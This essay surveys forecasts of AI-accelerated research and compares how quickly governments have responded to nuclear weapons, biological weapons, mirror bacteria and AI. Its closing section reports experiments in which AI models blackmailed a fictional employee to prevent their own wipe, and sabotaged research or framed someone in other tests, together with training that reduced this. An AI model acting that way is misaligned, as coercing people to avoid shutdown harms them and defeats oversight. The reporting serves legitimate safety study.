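MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb goes off about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, with President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

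Their argument is about research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. For AI, they combined two trends as they stood in early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, which is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

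As long as AI does only a small share of research, growth in its research effort hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, the total starts to grow nearly as fast as AI's share of the work did on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and quite possibly within one.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the ten years. A rough calculation gives a similar number. At 4 per cent a year, effort grows about 50-fold in an ordinary century. Making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes at least ten times as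 many researchers at each stage, so effort must reach at least 500 times its starting level by the end of the decade.

Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. In it, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model is enough for over three hundred years of progress. If AI does set off such a cycle, which they consider about as likely as not, effort could grow 25-fold a year.

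These figures leave a lot of room for error, but they also depend on applying the model far outside the range of the evidence behind it. Economists developed such models to describe research effort that grows by a few per cent a year. They have never seen it grow fivefold, so nobody knows whether the same relationship between effort and progress would hold.

### Fast laboratories and slow parliaments

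MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up much more than people and institutions do. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the last hundred years with the same inventions, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A year-long parliamentary inquiry would then report on technology that was ten years out of date at today's pace of progress. Safety depends on how much faster each side gets, as in the race between coordination and invention.

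Something like this is already happening inside AI companies. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers a study by Anthropic of its own staff, whose AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions or approve something. Without those waits, the agents could work up to five times as many hours. That gives competing companies a strong reason to let their agents go ahead without asking.

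Governments could also speed up this way, by letting AI draft the rules and then approve them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect humanity to lose its influence partly by handing over decisions because people are too slow, so a parliament that wants to keep control has to accept some delay.

The sciences won't all speed up equally either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where a lot can be done by reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Current use fits this pattern. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports on 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's models. Computer scientists are 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

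### What could hold research back

The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure, according to *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They think AI will probably widen this gap between publication and progress. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

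MacAskill and Moorhouse's model already accounts for the fact that adding researchers has not sped up progress. They explain this by arguing that ideas get harder to find. If so, millions of AI researchers would help a great deal. If the limit is instead how many new ideas scientists can test, understand and accept, more ideas would mainly add to the backlog.

Some people who build AI for science expect such a queue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts a wave of AI-generated ideas and treats checking them as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. This forecast does not measure how far testing has already fallen behind.

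A slow stage can limit how much AI speeds up a whole project. According to IT之家, researchers spend 28.6 per cent of their working time collecting data, but only 11.5 per cent of the research sessions with Claude are for that purpose. If AI did everything except the data collection ten times as fast, a project that now needs 100 hours would take 28.6 + 7.1 = 35.7 hours, so it would go 2.8 times as fast. Even if everything but the data collection took no time at all, the project would go only 3.5 times as fast. At 2.8 times today's pace, a technology 30 years away would arrive in almost eleven years.

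MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a slow field doesn't stop others from advancing quickly, so average progress across fields could still amount to a century's worth in a decade. They also argue that simulations can replace some experiments, and that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the rest. People would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to work in them. To be cautious, they raise their estimate of the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

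That allowance is generous only if thinking can substitute for laboratory work. In the 100-hour project, extra thinking can't raise the speed beyond 3.5 times the old one unless it also reduces the amount of data to collect. The point about averages also helps less than it seems to, because a century's worth of progress mostly in theorems might not bring a new weapon any closer, and a single fast-moving branch of biology could end the interval even if the rest of science stood still.

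Regulation and slow adoption would also slow change. A new drug does little good until regulators approve it, factories make it and doctors prescribe it. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that ordinary life will see a century's worth of change in a decade. They are much less reassuring about the interval, because a single group can cause a catastrophe with a new weapon without seeking approval or waiting for others to adopt it.

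### Can better judgment replace experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI gets results from few experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best data for training a small language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one powerful processor for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

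The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the uncertainty is large (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3 times the efficiency, it needed about 43 per cent of the computing time to get an equally good result. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human. Efficiency of this kind has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

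If laboratories could make the same saving, the 28.6 hours of data collection in the 100-hour project would shrink to about 12.4. With everything else ten times as fast, the project would take just under 20 hours, about a fifth of the original time. Better judgment could therefore shorten data collection considerably, though nobody has shown that skill at choosing AI experiments carries over to growing cells or testing materials. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems ran on a single processor, and scoring an answer usually took under ten minutes. On four of the problems, they also hid the scoring method, which is often unknown in real research. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, then fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

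The models reach good results sooner, but the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. An AI classified 540 of the models' answers and found that they all used only components already in the published literature. This matters less because the human experts' answers had no new components either. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent one.

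Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their result to an economic model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when improvements in AI software could sustain themselves. In the model, this requires each extra point on an index of AI capability to raise research effort by about 17 per cent. The economists' estimate of about 9 per cent was too low, but it left out the effect of choosing experiments better. Including that effect makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible, if AI does all the research. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

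A fairly small remaining role for people can therefore determine whether AI research takes off. AI research is also the easiest case, since its experiments run on computers. The interval is likely to be shortest for dangers that consist mainly of software, longer for those that need a laboratory, and longest for weapons that need new factories, at least until robots can build the factories.

### Can the other problems wait?

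MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that people should work only on alignment now and leave everything else to aligned AI. The case for that view is that misaligned AI would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while aligned AI would solve them by doing decades of thinking in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, but they think several kinds cannot.

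| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligent AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Yes | AI will soon make earlier efforts look tiny |
| Controlling nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | Weaker AI may be enough for a coup, and the winners would control any later AI |
| Rules for space and autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now, and these can last for decades |
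| Getting responsible people into office | No | Replacing leaders takes months or years |

Some agreements are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. If two countries are racing to build superintelligent AI, the one with a 20 per cent chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to its gamble on getting everything, because the first fifth of such great wealth is worth far more to it than the last. The favourite can reason the same way about its 80 per cent. Once one country has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. But the agreement has to bind a winner who may be stronger than everyone else combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope that AI could help.

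They also want people to prepare for using AI well, since officials can't benefit from its advice if they aren't allowed to use it. In early 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the procurement rules in advance might give a government several extra months of AI help, which could matter as much as years normally would if progress is very fast.

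Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, agrees that these problems can't wait, but doubts that people can solve them in time. He wants a global moratorium on superintelligence. He argues against waiting on the grounds that an aligned superintelligence either has fixed values, in which case people must settle the moral questions before they build it, or does what its masters say and lets them change its goals. The second kind would leave time for reflection, but the first person to control it could take over the world. If everyone had access, some people would use it to do enormous harm.

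He lists eight problems, including misuse, coups, gradual disempowerment and the welfare of AI systems, and points out that failing at even one could be catastrophic. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being solved, independently of the others, the chance of solving all eight is only 17 per cent. Guaranteeing that one is solved raises this to 21 per cent. A pause is attractive because the extra time could improve the odds on all eight, and raising each to 90 per cent would bring the overall chance to 43 per cent. But the calculation assumes that every failure on the list would ruin the future, which is doubtful for some of them. Permanent mass unemployment, for example, would be much less serious in a country that gave everyone a good income.

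One reader argued that the dilemma left out an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power but lets its values change through a legitimate process that many different groups must approve. Dickens replied that even this requires some values that nobody can ever change, and that choosing them slightly wrong could lock in a bad future. His reply shows that this approach is risky, but not that it's impossible. A rule against helping with coups also seems easier to get right than a complete moral philosophy. The reader still wanted AI development to pause or slow down.

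Another reader argued that nearly all of these problems reduce to a struggle over whose values go into the AI, because an AI fully aligned with a person would treat animals, digital minds and the unemployed as that person would want on reflection. Dickens accepted much of this but was not reassured, because he thinks people who love power would almost certainly win such a struggle. Someone else pointed out that a superintelligence might be brilliant at engineering but poor at philosophy, and so might get its owner's considered values wrong.

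A pause could also slow useful research. One reader believes humanity is heading for extinction from causes other than AI, and that only new science can prevent it. That would be a strong objection to halting research in general, but a weaker one to a moratorium on superintelligence alone, which would leave scientists with the AI they already have.

Dickens complains that research on these problems rarely mentions pausing. MacAskill and Moorhouse do discuss slowing down, without going as far as a moratorium. They suggest that a country with a large lead could give up some of it to be more cautious, and that mandatory safety tests would slow the fastest developers. They also suggest starting the acceleration earlier. If companies find better algorithms now, there will be less room for a sudden jump later, and people will have longer to adapt. So wanting more time can lead someone to recommend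 either slowing down or starting earlier. Starting earlier makes much less sense to someone who thinks alignment is far from solved than to someone who mainly fears the peak speed of progress.

During the interval, AI systems do a great deal of thinking, while elections and treaty negotiations go at something like their usual pace. A pause gives voters and diplomats more calendar time, but with less capable AI to help them. Technical work, such as designing a vaccine, can therefore wait for the interval more safely than anything that needs many people's consent. One of Dickens's readers wanted to combine these advantages by pausing once AI can greatly speed up work on these problems, while taking care that the pause didn't concentrate power. A pause would be most useful then, but governments and companies would also be very tempted to break the agreement.

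In Christiano's model, a pause would raise P1, the chance that people coordinate before dangerous AI exists, but starting a pause also takes a good deal of coordination. Dickens isn't certain that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort, but he expects it to be easier than solving every other problem quickly. A reader reported some success in lobbying Arizona politicians, including a state bill on AI transparency, which is encouraging but far from a worldwide ban. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to enforce than a ban on every cheap weapon, as long as building superintelligence takes enormous data centres.

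### Which technologies come first

We can't tell much from the average speed of progress about whether protective technologies will arrive before the dangerous ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. The dangers they list include engineered viruses, much larger nuclear arsenals, and swarms of insect-sized drones so small that one for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They also list protections, such as better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air.

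Acceleration can make a threat arrive before the protection against it, even if inventors think of the protection first. Suppose that at today's pace the lamps would take 20 months to perfect and four years to install, and a dangerous virus is ten years away. The lamps would be in place more than four years before the virus. If research goes ten times as fast but installation doesn't speed up, the virus arrives after one year, while the lamps still take two months to perfect and four years to install. People are then exposed for over three years. If robots could cut installation to ten months, the lamps would be ready just in time. Physical bottlenecks can therefore make the world more dangerous when they delay a defence by more than they delay a weapon.

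It isn't always clear which technologies are protective. A country with a perfect missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the defence was finished.

AI may also be worse at protective research than at other kinds. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. The test has only 92 pairs and relies on experts' opinions of proposals that nobody had carried out, so it can't show that AI would choose worse safety research in practice. But it gives some reason not to assume that AI will speed up safety research as much as other AI research.

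People can try to influence the order by funding protections early, but only against dangers they have thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many of the last century's challenges were far from foreseeable in 1925, even for someone trying hard to predict them. Physicists had not yet discovered the neutron, the particle that keeps a nuclear chain reaction going, so nobody could have worked out how soon the atomic bomb would arrive or what would protect a city from it.

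## How fast governments have responded to dangerous technology

The atomic bomb existed by 1945, and how and when governments responded to it gives a rough idea of how much political change can happen in a year, a decade or a quarter of a century. How fast the response looks depends a good deal on when one starts counting and what counts as a response. Governments can declare their concern within months, but they usually take years to agree on a binding rule, and even that may fall well short of coordination that stops everyone.

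### Nuclear weapons

The first response to the atomic bomb was quick. The United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on eliminating atomic weapons. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step from the uranium mine onwards and inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The proposed authority resembles Christiano's agency with sole access to the most dangerous technology.

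The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs before inspections began. Neither side would go first, and by the end of 1946 the plan had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. For the four years before that test, only the United States had bombs to give up, and a detailed proposal for doing so was ready within the first year.

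The next agreement began with an accident in March 1954, when fallout from the Castle Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people on nearby islands. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called on all countries to stop nuclear testing. According to Nielsen, the United States at first denied having harmed the islanders, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat published a paper proving that it had. Rotblat had left the American bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer building a bomb. Later in the 1950s he helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen says helped make the nuclear treaties possible.

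Formal talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958. The three countries that then had nuclear weapons stopped testing while they talked, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. They couldn't agree about underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes with the instruments of the time. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government offered no more than three.

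In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following June they had agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In July, negotiators in Moscow agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty came into force in October 1963, a year after the crisis, nine years after the Castle Bravo test and eighteen after Hiroshima.

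France and China didn't sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the countries that did sign carried out well over a thousand more nuclear tests underground. Governments didn't agree on a ban that included underground tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

Stopping the spread of the weapons took longer still. Ireland first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, while the five that had already tested one kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, so the treaty has probably achieved a lot. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left,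 and the two superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, and governments did not agree on stricter inspections until 1997.

### Biological weapons

In 1925, governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. The protocol still allowed governments to make these weapons, and several did. During the Second World War, the Japanese army spread plague in China.

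Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States lost little by this, because such weapons act slowly and unpredictably, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force three years later.

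That is fast for a treaty abolishing a whole class of weapon, but the negotiators left out inspections, and the convention still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it. For about twenty years, the countries that kept to the treaty had faced the largest biological weapons programme in history.

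Treaties of this kind also bind only governments, not private groups such as cults. In April 2004, two and a half years after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw private efforts to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. All UN members must obey such an order, so nearly 200 parliaments did not have to ratify it first. This may be the quickest legal way to bind the whole world, but any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, and each country has to enforce it at home.

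### Mirror bacteria

In both of these cases the weapons existed before governments tried to control them. With mirror bacteria, attempts at control came first. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, the viruses that prey on bacteria and most antibiotics work by fitting the shape of ordinary molecules, so they might do little against it.

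In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to make one. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. The risk is extrapolated from existing biology. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by researchers in Singapore, concedes that nobody can confirm parts of the risk without making the organism.

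Mirror bacteria ought to be an easy case for governments, since nobody has made them and by most accounts they would have no substantial benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear weapons, by contrast, were already in use when experts raised the alarm, and that they gave their owners a strategic advantage.

The first responses were statements and voluntary promises. During 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium, and several charitable foundations said they wouldn't fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In October, the Carnegie Endowment proposed starting with a code of conduct for scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the warning in February. That month, policy institutes in China and the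 United States jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended a global forum to set "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

A binding rule followed in July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this ban. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. President Trump had ordered a new policy in May 2025 with a 120-day deadline, which officials missed by about ten months. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to explain how they will apply the policy.

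The White House released a government-wide policy on high-risk life science research on 28 July (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not set out policy responses. They had presumably finished writing before the release, but they may also have overlooked a footnote in the policy.

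The U.S. Government admits in another footnote that stopping all such research by American organizations would take further legislation. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and it generally does not cover purely computational work. Public funding matters here because the main American, Chinese and European public funders supported early research into mirror biology, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes. But The Straits Times points out that there is no binding global ban, and that many existing rules do not cover privately funded work.

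Voluntary restraint may have achieved more so far. In February 2026, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Persuading a few dozen specialists was much quicker than negotiating a treaty, but persuasion will be less reliable if more people become able to do the work.

Governments that want a stricter ban must also decide what to forbid. Banning only the finished mirror organism might come too late, since the last steps toward it could be short, but banning the earlier steps would hold back useful medicine, because more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one mirror-image amino acid. Some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins. Participants at a US National Academies workshop discussed how to govern such milestones.

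Experts also disagree about whether rules can be adjusted as a technology develops. A speaker at the GESDA panel favoured "adaptive governance", meaning oversight that changes with the technology, because a law can take years to draft. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a RAND report that finds this approach offers little protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs and it may be too late to contain the organism after the first successful experiment. The report itself, by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), advises the United States to start on slow measures such as legislation and treaties at the same time as quicker ones. This seems the safer advice for mirror bacteria, because adaptive governance depends on learning from mistakes and the first mistake may not be survivable.

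Ten years' notice is long by historical standards, but it depends on research continuing at its usual pace. Amodei has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time considerably. If research had sped up tenfold on the day of the warning, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, somebody could have made a mirror bacterium in December 2025, seven months before the American rule. At three times the usual pace, the date would be April 2028. That might leave time for national laws, but governments would have to agree on a worldwide treaty faster than they did on either the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

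### AI

When governments could have known about the dangers of AI is less clear. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies joined hundreds of researchers in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Counting from then, governments took five months to produce a declaration, signed by 28 countries, including China and the United States, at Bletchley Park in England, and longer to produce binding rules.

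The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties to assess and reduce the largest risks from the most capable models took effect in August 2025, more than four years later. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, and states have acted instead. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53.

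*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the terms of the California and New York laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the third state law.

| Law | In effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
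| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws bind the companies, and their requirements have become stricter within a year or so. But they mainly let outsiders see what developers are doing. A developer that publishes its framework and reports its accidents can still build more powerful systems. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

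International responses have so far been declarations. António Guterres raised AI in 2017, in his first address to the opening of the General Assembly as UN Secretary-General. Only two other leaders mentioned it then, he recalled in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026, after the United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). In July, nine years after Guterres's speech, the panel published a preliminary report, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

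China and the United States have moved a little closer on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this.

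Also in November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) lists China, the United States, Google and Meta among those that did not sign. Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). If countries agreed on a binding treaty by that deadline, they would have gone from call to treaty faster than governments did in any of the earlier cases.

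Officials can act faster by asking a company directly, but the company can refuse. The US National Security Agency reportedly made such a request about cryptography research in December 2026.

### Would rivals have reason to agree?

In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith argues that it may be too pessimistic to see little point in such diplomacy because every country is expected to race ahead. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

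If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing gives the country a 50% chance of a world on its own terms, while restraint gives it a 90% chance of a compromise. Racing is worthwhile in that case only if the country values its own terms more than 1.8 times as much as the compromise. If neither side values its own terms that highly, both can hold back without being forced to, as long as each expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will race anyway.

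His example is about AI that might escape control, so solving alignment would change it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing with aligned AI carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction and restraint a 1 per cent risk. Racing would then be worthwhile for any country that valued its own terms at least about 1 per cent more than a compromise. Rivals would lose the fear that might have held them back, although the technologies they were racing toward might be just as dangerous for everybody else.

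This fits the treaty record. Nixon gave up biological weapons when he thought they offered little advantage. South Africa dismantled its few nuclear weapons around 1990 and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have all kept theirs. During the interval, coordination should be easiest against technologies that are as dangerous to their owners as to everyone else, such as mirror bacteria, and hardest against those that let one country win.

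### How much can happen in a few years?

The table shows the time from a prominent public warning or event to the first binding rule covering all or an important part of the danger. The starting points are partly a matter of choice. For biological weapons, for example, counting from the British proposal of 1968 instead of the Geneva Protocol would shorten the lag from almost fifty years to less than seven.

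| Danger | Starting point | First binding rule in effect | Lag | What remained uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | March 1954 | October 1963 | 9 years 7 months | Underground tests, countries that didn't sign |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | August 1945 | March 1970 | 24 years 7 months | Existing arsenals, countries outside the treaty |
| Making biological weapons | June 1925 | March 1975 | 49 years 9 months | Secret programmes, for lack of inspections |
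| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | July 2026 (US funding only) | 1 year 7 months | Most private research, other countries |
| Catastrophic risks from AI | May 2023 | August 2025 (EU only) | 2 years 3 months | Most of the world, with no global treaty |

An optimist can point out that the two most recent responses were the fastest, and that one of them came before the technology existed. Shocks have also produced quick agreements, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and notes many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale. Nielsen thinks disasters caused by AI would radically change what is realistic, so he wants people to develop ambitious proposals now, before governments become willing to listen.

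The pessimist's answer is that the faster responses were weaker. The two short lags at the bottom of the table are for rules that bind one country or group of countries, which are easier to make than the treaties behind the three long lags above them. The Biological Weapons Convention came quickly after Britain proposed it because it had no inspectors, and the test ban came quickly because negotiators gave up on banning the tests that were hard to detect. Inspections meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons took 25 years to put in place, and several countries got the weapons anyway.

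Much of the record fits both readings. The Cuban missile crisis made leaders willing to sign a test ban, but diplomats had been working on one for over four years, and both sides knew which tests they could detect from a distance. A shock seems to shorten the last stage of reaching an agreement much more than the earlier ones. If the interval lasts only two or three years, governments could probably complete an agreement if they had already worked out its terms and inspection methods, but the record gives little reason to expect them to invent and enforce a new one in that time.

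These are only a few cases, remembered because the weapons were so dangerous, and they come from a world that survived. Nielsen writes that a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear war on at least two occasions. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. If the risk of such a war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would have been 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent. Survivors would see eight decades without nuclear war in either case, so their survival doesn't show that the response was fast enough.

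None of the earlier negotiators had AI. It could have saved little time on drafting, since the final test-ban talks took less than two weeks. It might have helped more with detection, because better ways to tell an explosion from an earthquake would have reduced the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Nielsen mentions a modern equivalent, methods that let an inspector confirm a fact about a warhead without learning its design secrets. AI could speed up this research along with the rest of science, but it might not speed up ratification, which took three years for the Biological Weapons Convention.

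## Experiments and incidents with current AI systems

AI systems now work for hours without supervision and, unlike bombs, have instructions they can disobey. When one causes harm, we can therefore ask whether it disobeyed or did what someone asked. Better alignment could have prevented the harm only if the system disobeyed.

Some cases are hard to classify because a system can stick to its task and still do things that the people who set it would never have wanted. Christiano defines alignment by what operators want, not by how they word a request, so these cases count as alignment failures.

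### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several companies in made-up dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Nobody had asked for blackmail, so this is a fairly clear case of disobedience.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such behavior out of Anthropic's models. The researchers did much of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its results over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

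| Extra training | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much material of that kind | About 1% |
| Conversations in which Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% or less |

Thousands of examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little, while examples that included the reasons helped a great deal. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, although in these conversations the user faced the difficult choice and Claude only had to answer. But the answers had to be good. Claude normally rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers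 skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

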